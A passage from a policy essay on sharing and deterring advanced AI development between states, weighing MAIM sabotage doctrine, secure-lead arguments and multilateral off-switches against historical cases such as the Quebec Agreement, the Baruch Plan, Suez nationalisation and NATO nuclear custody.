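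Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, question whether even successful sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. As with the kill switches, the threat works only if defying it leaves a state worse off than obeying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its intentions. Rivals could then justify stronger measures, but by then the two sides would be close to the war the doctrine is meant to prevent.

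Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a victim could always tell who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because MAIM works by stopping projects and does not depend on retaliation. But they also want early, mild attacks to serve as warnings. A victim that cannot identify its attacker does not know whom to negotiate with or what would satisfy them, and it may blame the wrong country.

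The victim may also retaliate. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think such threats could deter China from sabotage. China also might not want to attack. Karl Mueller suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China could let the United States reach AGI first, steal the research and try to make better use of it.

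Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war with or without their doctrine, MAIM. They are right that the motive for preventive attack would exist without it. But MAIM also asks governments to prepare attacks and leave their own data centres exposed, which could make a crisis more dangerous if the planned communication failed. It would also prolong the wait for superintelligence. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that this ambiguous period, when states can easily misjudge each other, is the main source of danger. Miles Brundage fears speed more, because hurried developers neglect safety.

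### Would the threat protect a shared system?

A host state that seized a shared system and raced ahead would face sabotage from its former partners as well as from rivals. The expected damage would make seizure less attractive, as a larger *d* does in Powell's model. The partners would also know far more about the system than an outside spy agency could, at least until the host expelled their staff.

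However, a host could seize the system without crossing the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, because that line concerns what an AI does rather than who controls it. The host could take over by legal order and run the system as before, without starting a recursion. Its partners would lose their share, but an outside power might see no new reason to attack. To protect their share, the partners would have to announce in advance that expelling them would provoke sabotage. They could recognise an expulsion immediately, but not the gradual tightening of government control that the Cairo Review predicts.

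The threat could also endanger a shared system before anyone seized it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an international "CERN for AI" as a variant of the "monopoly strategy", in which one project tries to control advanced AI. They reject the American version of that strategy because China would not wait for it to succeed. China might also see MacAskill's American-dominated Intelsat for AGI as an American attempt at monopoly.

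Members might strike as well. A partner that expects the host to expel it can disable the system most easily while its staff still have access, so it has a reason to act on suspicion. A host that knows this has a reason to expel foreign staff early.

MAIM also conflicts with the security a shared system needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, explains that security under a sabotage regime must be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for states to watch and disable each other's projects. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. But in a shared system, the weaker security that helps partners deter the host could also let any of them steal the weights.

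### The argument for a secure lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early case for a clear American lead in AI. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could use some of its lead to work on safety, while a country in a close race could not. For example, a developer that needs a year to make its system safe can take that year and still finish first if it has an 18-month lead, but not if it has a six-month lead.

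Dario Amodei has made a related argument about power. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, he wrote that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage." His more recent call for AI companies to slow down does not necessarily contradict this, since a leader that spends part of its lead on safety also slows down. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has gone further and suggested a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.

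Wildeford and Delaney write that a leader could resist MAIM by hardening its data centres, hiding its progress and committing itself to massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. It would also preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, which they say might be used to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

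The model by Roussel and colleagues gives some support to the claim that a secure leader can be cautious. In the earlier winner-takes-all example, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if both states race. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and pauses while the other races, a catastrophe can happen only if the racing state wins, and the risk falls to about 6%. If the lead is 0.4, the leader prefers to pause even if it considers losing control no worse than losing the race, and the risk is at most about 1%. A larger lead makes this race safer because the cautious state is more likely to win.

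A larger lead lets the leader be careful, but it also gives the laggard more to fear, and the model leaves out the possibility that the laggard attacks. With a gap of 0.4, the laggard has only about an 8% chance of winning even if it races, and a nuclear-armed state in that position might turn to sabotage or war.

American promises would not remove that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a US promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. Delaney considers a stronger commitment, in which the United States would train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. He suspects that Washington would not want to bind itself so tightly. China would also need a way to check that the AI really had the rule.

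Delaney adds that a state able to defeat China might still decide against it, because it could lose trade or even some of its own cities. Fearon goes further in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so a leader still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival or force it to give way on vital matters. If he is right, a secure lead is less frightening and less valuable. Mueller cautions in another chapter that governments act on what they believe about AI, so a mistaken fear of domination could still lead to an attack.

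The strongest member of a leading coalition may also stop needing the others. Suppose an American-led coalition is 18 months ahead of China, and its allies' chips, money and researchers account for six of those months. If the United States needs 12 months to make its system safe, it could drop the allies and still have enough time. If the coalition were only 12 months ahead, dropping them would leave the United States six months short. A longer lead therefore makes it easier both to be careful and to exclude partners. The allies might demand guarantees before they contribute, but the commitment problem would apply to these too.

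The leader would have more reason to keep its allies if building AGI first did not decide the competition. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI, less the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. In a long competition, allies would remain useful as suppliers and customers after the leader had built its first AGI.

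Some strategists at RAND would reduce the danger by making AI projects harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disruption. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience, along with mutual restraint, over threats of preventive war. Resilience undermines MAIM, because the threat of sabotage cannot deter anyone whose project can survive it. It could also help a host keep a shared system running after seizing it.

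### Giving many states the power to stop

A hybrid of sharing and deterrence would let several states halt dangerous AI development without attacking anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that joint off-switches could make MAIM more stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes a broader "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work around the world. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would impose such a stop. A more centralised design would place most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organisation, which could cut off a project's access to chips. Each member state would keep its own means of intervening in case one country captured the organisation.

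Giving more states this power makes the threat more credible. In the earlier kill switch example, a 40% chance of losing the system was enough to deter the host from seizing it. One partner with a 30% chance of acting would not be enough. If partners decided independently and each could halt the system alone, two would raise the chance to 51% and eight to 94%. But if the host could bribe or frighten them all in the same way, their decisions would not be independent, and eight partners might be no more likely to act than one.

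Shutting down a project under agreed rules is less likely to start a war than bombing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high for both an American national project and a regime of sabotage, but low for an Off Switch followed by a halt. These ratings are judgements by people who favour a halt and acknowledge that it would be hard to implement.

The leading state would first have to let others stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger of sabotage to push rivals towards inspection and enforceable agreements. *Refining MAIM* instead recommends using threats to enforce earlier and more visible limits, such as caps on chip production or on how many chips can be gathered in one place. That would give states more time to respond but also delay some of AI's benefits.

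The centralised design would make violations easier to see, but would also make the facilities more valuable to seize. A country that hosted half of the world's frontier compute could gain far more from a single takeover than if the chips were spread among rivals. Other states would need a way to disable those facilities even after the host had expelled their staff.

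## Atomic energy, 1943–1949: a shared project closed, a second never built

Governments have twice tried to share atomic technology, which looked as powerful then as advanced AI does today. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and soon afterwards the Americans shut them out. In 1946, American officials proposed giving all dangerous atomic work to an international authority, and asked what would happen if a country seized the plants on its soil, but governments never created the authority.

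### A partnership that ended with the war

Britain started the first serious bomb programme. American officials suggested combining the two countries' work in 1941, but the British were ahead and saw little reason to agree. By 1943 the American project was far larger, and its managers had stopped sharing most of what they learned. Britain, short of resources, paused its own programme and moved its experts into the American one as a junior partner (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

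Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed the terms at Quebec on 19 August 1943. They wanted to avoid unnecessary duplication (International Churchill Society, 2023). Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes. Scientists working on the same problems could exchange everything. Information about large plants could be shared only if it would help finish the project sooner, and the committee would decide each case. Churchill also let the American president decide how much of any post-war commercial benefit Britain would get.

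Britain therefore had a veto over the use of the bomb but no plants for making one. The factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) noted in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that Britain and Canada shared mainly raw materials, theory and some practical know-how with the Americans.

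In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. It said that full military and commercial collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and the American officials responsible for atomic policy found they had no authenticated copy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of the note with a covering letter. The State Department later published the letter as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

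Congress knew nothing of these promises in 1946, when it debated mainly whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. In February the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the joint project. Support for secrecy then grew. The Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, became law that August and barred officials from giving any foreign country, including allies, information about making or using fissile material.

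Churchill later claimed that McMahon had told him Congress would not have passed the act if it had seen the Quebec Agreement. That may be true, but the executive branch had already started to withdraw from cooperation. In November 1945 President Truman had signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help building its own plants the following April, he refused, saying he had not understood the statement to require it. By then his officials had the photograph of the Hyde Park note, so a missing document cannot explain the refusal.

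The promises also had a weak legal basis. The UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), an entry in its treaty records, lists the Quebec Agreement as a treaty in force from the day of signing. In the United States it was a president's private undertaking, which the Senate had never approved and an ordinary statute could override. This created a commitment problem between close allies, because Britain could not have enforced the agreement in court and had little to withhold. The Americans had needed British scientists in 1943, but by 1946 they had working plants and a tested bomb.

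Britain still had some leverage. When leading members of Congress learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over the use of American bombs, they wanted it removed. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have two years' output of uranium from the Belgian Congo. In return it got limited technical information, but nothing on weapons.

Britain responded mainly by building a bomb alone. A small group of ministers secretly made the decision in January 1947, and Britain tested its first device in October 1952, about six years after the McMahon Act. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that autumn, and Washington became keener to pool research with allies. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States exchange weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only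 Britain met. The two governments signed a defence agreement that July, and their nuclear partnership has continued since.

The pessimists were partly right, because the United States, as host, took sole control as soon as it could manage alone, and did so without force. But Congress was trying to protect a secret, not to dominate Britain. That secret had already leaked through Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos who passed information to Moscow during the war. Excluding the British delayed an ally and did little to slow the Soviet Union. Britain recovered its place because its scientists had taken their knowledge home and its government could afford to repeat the work. A partner that had contributed only money would have had much less to build on.

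### An authority designed with seizure in mind

While Congress debated the McMahon bill, the State Department was working on a much larger plan. The United Nations had set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, and the American delegate needed a proposal. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. The other members were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, and three industrial executives.

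The consultants first tried to design a system in which each country ran its own atomic plants and inspectors checked that nobody made bombs. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. Peaceful and military work shared most of the steps from mine to bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. A single plant of the Oak Ridge type might need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want a career looking for bad faith, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new methods. Worst of all, a government that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

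They proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations do all the dangerous work. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, make plutonium, enrich uranium and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought unsuitable for bombs. The Authority's own plants would have to generate about as much power as these safer reactors, so it would become a very large electricity producer inside its member states.

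This arrangement would have made cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, inspectors would not need to work out what anyone else's mine was for, because, as Barnard and colleagues wrote, "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal".

A host country could still seize the Authority's plants, and the consultants did not think guards would stop it, because a United Nations force at each plant would be "little more than a token" against the host's army. Instead, they proposed that the Authority spread its plants and stockpiles among several nations, so that if one seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small and, where possible, diluted. According to the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's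 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a seizure would then be "an instantaneous dramatic danger signal", and the country responsible would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to matter in a war.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Authority has ten plants, and each could make material for one bomb a month once a government had converted it. If all ten are in one country, that country can seize them and no other country has plants to convert in response. If it has only four, and the others convert their six a month later, it gets a lead of four bombs and loses it within two more months. If the others take six months to respond, the lead grows to 24 bombs and lasts another year. Spreading the plants prevents a permanent monopoly, but the size of the temporary lead depends on how fast the other hosts act and whether they act together.

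Even if this plan had worked, the outcome would have been grim. After a seizure, the other countries would have protected themselves from domination by making their own bombs, starting the arms race that the Authority was supposed to prevent. Countries without plants would have had to depend on those that had them. The expected warning time also rested partly on a mistake. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that fuel cannot be denatured in the way the consultants believed. A government that seized a large stock of usable material might have needed much less than a year to make a bomb.

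The consultants acknowledged that in the meantime, with every existing plant in the United States, nations that feared America could rely only on its peaceful intentions or on their own secret projects.

### Who would disarm first

The consultants left the timetable to diplomats. They thought the order of the steps would decide whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether the finished system worked. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The United States would also release information in stages, and could leave details of the bomb itself until last. The committee estimated that what the Americans had to reveal during the negotiations might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year programme.

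Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote it. He presented his plan, which put international controls before the surrender of atomic weapons, to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that put the ban on weapons first.

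| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns and runs it | The Authority runs the most dangerous parts; private firms do more of the mining and refining | States keep their plants and promise not to make bombs |
| First step | International control of raw materials | A survey that would reveal Soviet uranium and plants | A ban on atomic weapons |
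| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not covered | Swift and certain, possibly including atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not covered | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

The consultants had deliberately avoided the questions of punishment and the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Baruch made both central to his plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes his penalties as automatic and says the United States would have eliminated its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb.

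Abolishing the veto would have changed little, because no Security Council vote could have made it easy to punish a great power. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do what they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of what the Council decided. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Acheson made similar criticisms. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

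At the end of December the UN commission approved his plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to kill it, because a control system without the Soviet Union had no purpose. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although delegates kept debating it into 1948.

### Why the talks failed

One explanation is mistrust. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the spy ring in Canada had come to light just as the consultants were writing. Moscow also feared inspection because a survey of its atomic sites would show American bombers where to strike, and several American generals and commentators openly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would therefore have looked dangerous to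 Moscow. Mistrust made every proposal harder to accept, but it was partly a result of the other causes, since Stalin had an obvious reason to distrust a country that was still making bombs.

The order of the plan's stages mattered too. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda* also criticized the stages, asking why the United States could go on making bombs through most of them.

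Suppose that a completed agreement is worth 3 to each side and no agreement is worth 1. The Soviet Union allows the survey first, and is left with −2 if the United States then walks away. It should agree only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the Americans will finish the process. In Gromyko's order, the United States disarms first and gets −5 if the Soviet Union builds a bomb in secret, so it needs to be more than 75% confident that the Soviet Union won't. If each side thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will keep its word, neither order works. Smaller steps could help. If a side betrayed after one step were left with 0.8, it would need only about a 9% chance that the other side would keep its word.

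Bombs could have been dismantled a few at a time in exchange for inspections, carried out one region at a time. Neither delegation proposed a fair exchange of this kind, and a better timetable would have saved the talks only if both governments wanted the end result.

Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. After August 1945 he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb, opposed foreign inspectors and seemed unworried by an arms race. Historians have published papers from his personal files with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The papers, mostly from the last months of 1946, show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* adds that the two men did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or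 even desirable.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. The remark fits both a prisoner's dilemma, in which Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did and no reassurance could have changed his mind, and a trust dilemma, in which he wanted it because he expected them to keep theirs. His indifference to an arms race suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody tested him with an offer that would have required the United States to give up much.

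American leaders were not ready to make one. They had demobilised most of their army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Many also expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore to catch up soon. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had for international control by mid-1946 and kept talking for propaganda, as the Soviet Union did. Baruch's team would support only a deal that required no substantial American concession. Meanwhile, both countries continued their bomb programmes.

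Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. They think a better process would probably not have produced an agreement, though something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 might have. They caution that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is much less well documented than the American. The evidence best supports the explanation that neither government wanted an agreement on the other's terms, and that the order of steps then gave each a respectable reason to refuse.

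### Four years with the only bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons until August 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical precedent for the decisive advantage that strategists expect from superintelligence, but it brought much less than they might predict. It did not get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe. Secretary of State James Byrnes became more willing to share control in late 1945 partly because the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

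One reason is that the arsenal was small. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949. Using them would also have meant fighting the Soviet army in Europe, and bombs alone could not occupy a continent or stop research in another country.

The United States also had a motive for preventive war, since it expected to grow weaker relative to the Soviet Union, and in Fearon's model a state in that position may attack while it is still strong. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known as a pacifist, argued for threatening war while there was time, and some generals agreed. Truman's government did not attack. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought that a surprise attack was un-American and that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union.

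They also misjudged how long the American lead would last. Barnard and colleagues expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years later. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientists, had come closer in 1944, when they warned that others could catch up within four years. Because many officials did not expect the lead to end so soon, their restraint is weak evidence that a leader will hold back when it knows its lead is about to end. Support for preventive war grew after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb and attacking had become more dangerous.

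### What carries over to AI

The McMahon Act offers the closer parallel for countries that depend on another country's AI. The plants were already on American soil, so the United States only had to change the law on who could have the information, without seizing anything. A published, Senate-approved treaty would be a stronger promise than a note in the president's files, and Congress would at least know what it was breaking. It would still not be fully secure, since American courts apply a later act of Congress over a conflicting earlier treaty. Britain's recovery suggests that partners should insist on placing their own engineers inside a shared project, because people who have built a system can help build another.

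Dispersing data centres would be the AI equivalent of the Authority's spread of plants, but the effect would differ because models can be copied. A country that seized four of ten atomic plants would have had only those four, whereas a country that seizes one data centre holding usable weights has the whole model and can run it on any other chips it owns. Its partners may have the whole model too, in which case they can respond without building anything new, and the balance depends on how much compute each side has. Copying also weakens the Authority's other protection, its monopoly, because model weights, unlike uranium mines, can be stolen over a network.

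Seizing a shared AI system would probably give the other partners much less warning. The consultants counted on a year's warning because a government would have to convert factories and manufacture weapons. A model that serves hospitals could serve an army from the same data centre after new instructions and perhaps some further training. Partners would see soldiers at the gates but might not notice a change in how the chips were being used.

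Their rule that possession alone is a violation has an AI counterpart. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which would also spare inspectors from judging intentions. This limit would be harder to enforce because AI chips are already in use across the economy, and private companies own most of them. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so governments could have put it under international ownership without disrupting much industry.

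The American monopoly is also an uncertain guide to how long a lead in AI would last. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. The Soviet Union could therefore regain much of its security with far fewer bombs than the United States. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power, so a state that came second might never reach an equivalent of the first Soviet bomb test in 1949. But copying the leader's model weights could let it catch up in days.

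Some writers conclude that governments should attempt less. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligence, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Governments took that course with atomic energy in 1957, when they created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian plants that remain in national hands. Barnard and colleagues had rejected a similar system, and three countries had the bomb by the time the agency opened.

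## Suez, NATO's nuclear weapons, the Soviet arsenal and Intelsat

The United States could shut Britain out of atomic work in 1946 because the plants stood on American soil and Americans could run them without help. Other hosts of shared systems have been in weaker positions. A foreign-owned company operated the Suez Canal in Egypt. Turkey and other NATO members hosted American nuclear weapons, and Ukraine inherited Soviet missiles that it could not fire. The members of Intelsat shared satellites that only one of them could launch. The outcome in each case depended on who physically held the system, what a state would have gained by seizing it, and whether the others could have detected the seizure and responded.

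### Suez: a host that could run the canal alone

The Suez Canal Company was legally Egyptian, but its headquarters were in Paris, many of its shareholders were French, and the British government owned 44% of it. Its right to run the canal was due to end in 1968, when Egypt would take over. In a separate treaty, the Convention of Constantinople of 1888, Britain, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and others agreed that the canal would stay open to all nations in peace and war, according to Milestone Documents' *Gamal Abdel Nasser on the Nationalization of the Suez Canal*.

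The last British troops guarding the canal left in June 1956. In July the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and a week later Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the canal company. Few people abroad expected it. In the speech announcing this, Nasser (1956) used a code word to order his security forces to occupy the company's offices in Egypt.

The *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (1956) dissolved the company's management and froze its assets in Egypt and abroad. It promised shareholders the previous day's closing price on the Paris stock exchange, but only after Egypt had received all the company's property. It also forbade employees to leave their jobs without permission, and threatened those who did with prison and the loss of their pensions. A government that seized an AI developer would also need to keep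 the staff, and could threaten them in the same way.

Britain and France expected canal traffic to stop without the foreign pilots who steered ships through. Most of those pilots left in September with the canal company's encouragement, but Egypt kept traffic moving with its own pilots and new recruits. The main user countries then formed an association to help their ships exercise the right of passage. The association said in its founding declaration, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1957), that it would seek the cooperation of the Egyptian authorities, and it had no other practical way to get a ship through.

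Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret arrangement with Britain and France, whose own troops landed a week later. Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it. The United States refused to support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw, and the British and French had left by Christmas. Ships had used the canal for three months under Egyptian management, but the attempt to retake it closed it for about five. The host, rather than its former partners, had the power to shut the canal, and the attackers needed it open.

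Egypt reopened the canal on its own terms. UPI's *Egypt to open Suez, run it alone* (1957) reported that there would be no foreign supervision, and that British and French ships could pass if they paid their tolls to Egypt. In a declaration to the United Nations that April, Egypt promised free passage under the 1888 treaty and tolls at the rate it had agreed with the company in 1936. It could raise tolls by up to 1% in any twelve months, and would negotiate or accept arbitration over larger increases. Under a draft in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State*, unresolved disputes about the treaty would go to the International Court of Justice. In July the foreign minister, Fawzi (1957), accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction over such disputes.

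The canal's users had wanted an agreed system. At the UN Security Council, one delegate complained that they had received "a unilateral declaration", although Egypt had registered it as an international agreement. Despite the promise of passage for everyone, Nasser's spokesman said in May 1957 that no ship under the Israeli flag would pass, and claimed a right of self-defence, according to COJS's *May 17, 1957 Abdel Kader Hatem*.

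The shareholders settled a year later with the help of the World Bank. According to Hansard (1958), the record of the British Parliament, Egypt agreed to compensation of 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, or about $81 million. The company already had 5.3 million of this in tolls that shipowners had kept paying in Paris and London after the nationalisation. Egypt would pay the other 23 million in six yearly instalments without interest. At a 5% interest rate, those instalments were worth about 20 million on the day of signing.

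The company also kept its assets outside Egypt, which Nasser's decree had claimed but Egypt could not reach. The British government thought these terms better than the decree's. If an AGI company kept property abroad, as Bostrom advises, its owners would probably also have something to bargain with after a seizure, but foreign assets did not deter Nasser.

The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations argued that seizing the Suez Canal Company left Egypt's treaty obligations untouched, and for most of the canal's users this proved nearly true. Egypt wanted the tolls, so it needed customers. A government that seized an AI model for its revenue might likewise keep selling access to foreigners, but one that wanted a military lead would not have that reason to do so.

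### American bombs behind allied fences

In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Typically the ally owned the aircraft or missile and the Americans kept custody of the warhead, because American law, strict since the McMahon Act, forbade giving a bomb to another country. But the weapons had to be ready within minutes, so crews attached the warheads in advance. For some missiles, an American officer and an allied officer each held a key needed to launch it. James Ramey, who directed the staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, objected to the arrangement. He wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the United States had at most joint custody, although officials had assured Congress in 1958 that custody would stay American.

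Members of the committee toured the storage sites in 1960 and came back alarmed. Turkey had a military coup that year, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research library in Washington, show that the committee's staff feared coup leaders "might seize control of one or more of the inadequately protected weapons." The staff had heard that NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, twice came close to ordering all the weapons out of Turkey. Norstad denied it and said his officers had only done a routine review of their evacuation plans.

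American officials inspected ten sites in April 1962. One of them wrote in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already mounted for use, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. Allied soldiers guarded the gates at the missile and air force sites, while the American custodians watched and accounted for the warheads. At the Jupiter missile sites, the inspector called American custody "essentially symbolic".

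President Kennedy ordered coded locks two months later. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered every nuclear weapon with NATO forces, including American units. A device would keep the weapon from working until someone entered the right number. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things that such a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

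- It could stop a deranged individual from setting off a weapon. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive here.
- It could satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control. Wiesner left that question to others.
- It could stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle. Wiesner expected the locks to deter this.
- It could make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it. The locks could not guarantee this, because a captor might bypass them. It would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them.

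The protection also depended on who knew the number. Wiesner pointed out that commanders at any level could hold it and, in an emergency, give it to the American custodian at the site. The weapon would then be as ready to fire as before, but no better protected against anyone who could force the custodian to talk. Keys to a shared AI system would have the same weakness if the people who held them worked in the host's data centre.

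Another American official of the period, quoted in a briefing reprinted by OpEdNews, recognized that a lock could not keep anyone from taking the weapon but "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure." Suppose a usable bomb is worth 10 to the leaders of a coup, and they lose 3 by trying to get one, whether or not they succeed. They should try if they think their chance of getting a working bomb is more than 30%. A lock that cuts the chance from 90% to 10% turns an expected gain of 6 into an expected loss of 2. A determined captor might still break the lock. Later designs encrypted the information needed to fire the weapon, and some could disable the warhead if anyone tampered with it.

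A locked bomb still contains nuclear material, and a government with skilled physicists and enough time might rebuild it. The locks therefore gave Washington time to respond, but stopping that government still depended on the response.

In July 1974 Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. The American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, gave an order concerning aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official history from the OSD Historical Office, blacks out the order's contents. But Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the British foreign secretary that nuclear weapons in the two countries "had been secured", which suggests that Schlesinger was worried about the safety of those weapons.

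That same month Greece seized an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo. Greece took ammunition it could fire but left the nuclear weapons alone. The locks may help explain why it left them, but so would the far harsher response it could expect for taking a nuclear bomb.

Congress cut off military aid to Turkey in 1975, and Turkey closed most American installations in response. At a White House meeting that August, General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that during the takeovers "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the nuclear storage sites. An American officer who lost contact with the outside could decide to open fire, and Brown wanted to allow this only during an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turks that there had been a mistake and then removing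 the weapons. Turkey made no move against the weapons, but American guards might have fired on the soldiers who wandered in and started a battle between allies.

The worry returned in July 2016, when part of the Turkish army attempted a coup. The authorities cut outside power to Incirlik, an air base where the United States kept nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. In 2019, during a dispute over Syria, the National Security Archive put the number of bombs there at 50. President Erdogan had recently complained that Turkey was not allowed nuclear weapons of its own. Turkey is not known to have tried to take the bombs either time.

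A nuclear bomb can deter an enemy without ever being unlocked, but an AI model has to be decrypted and running to be useful.

### Ukraine had the missiles and Moscow had the codes

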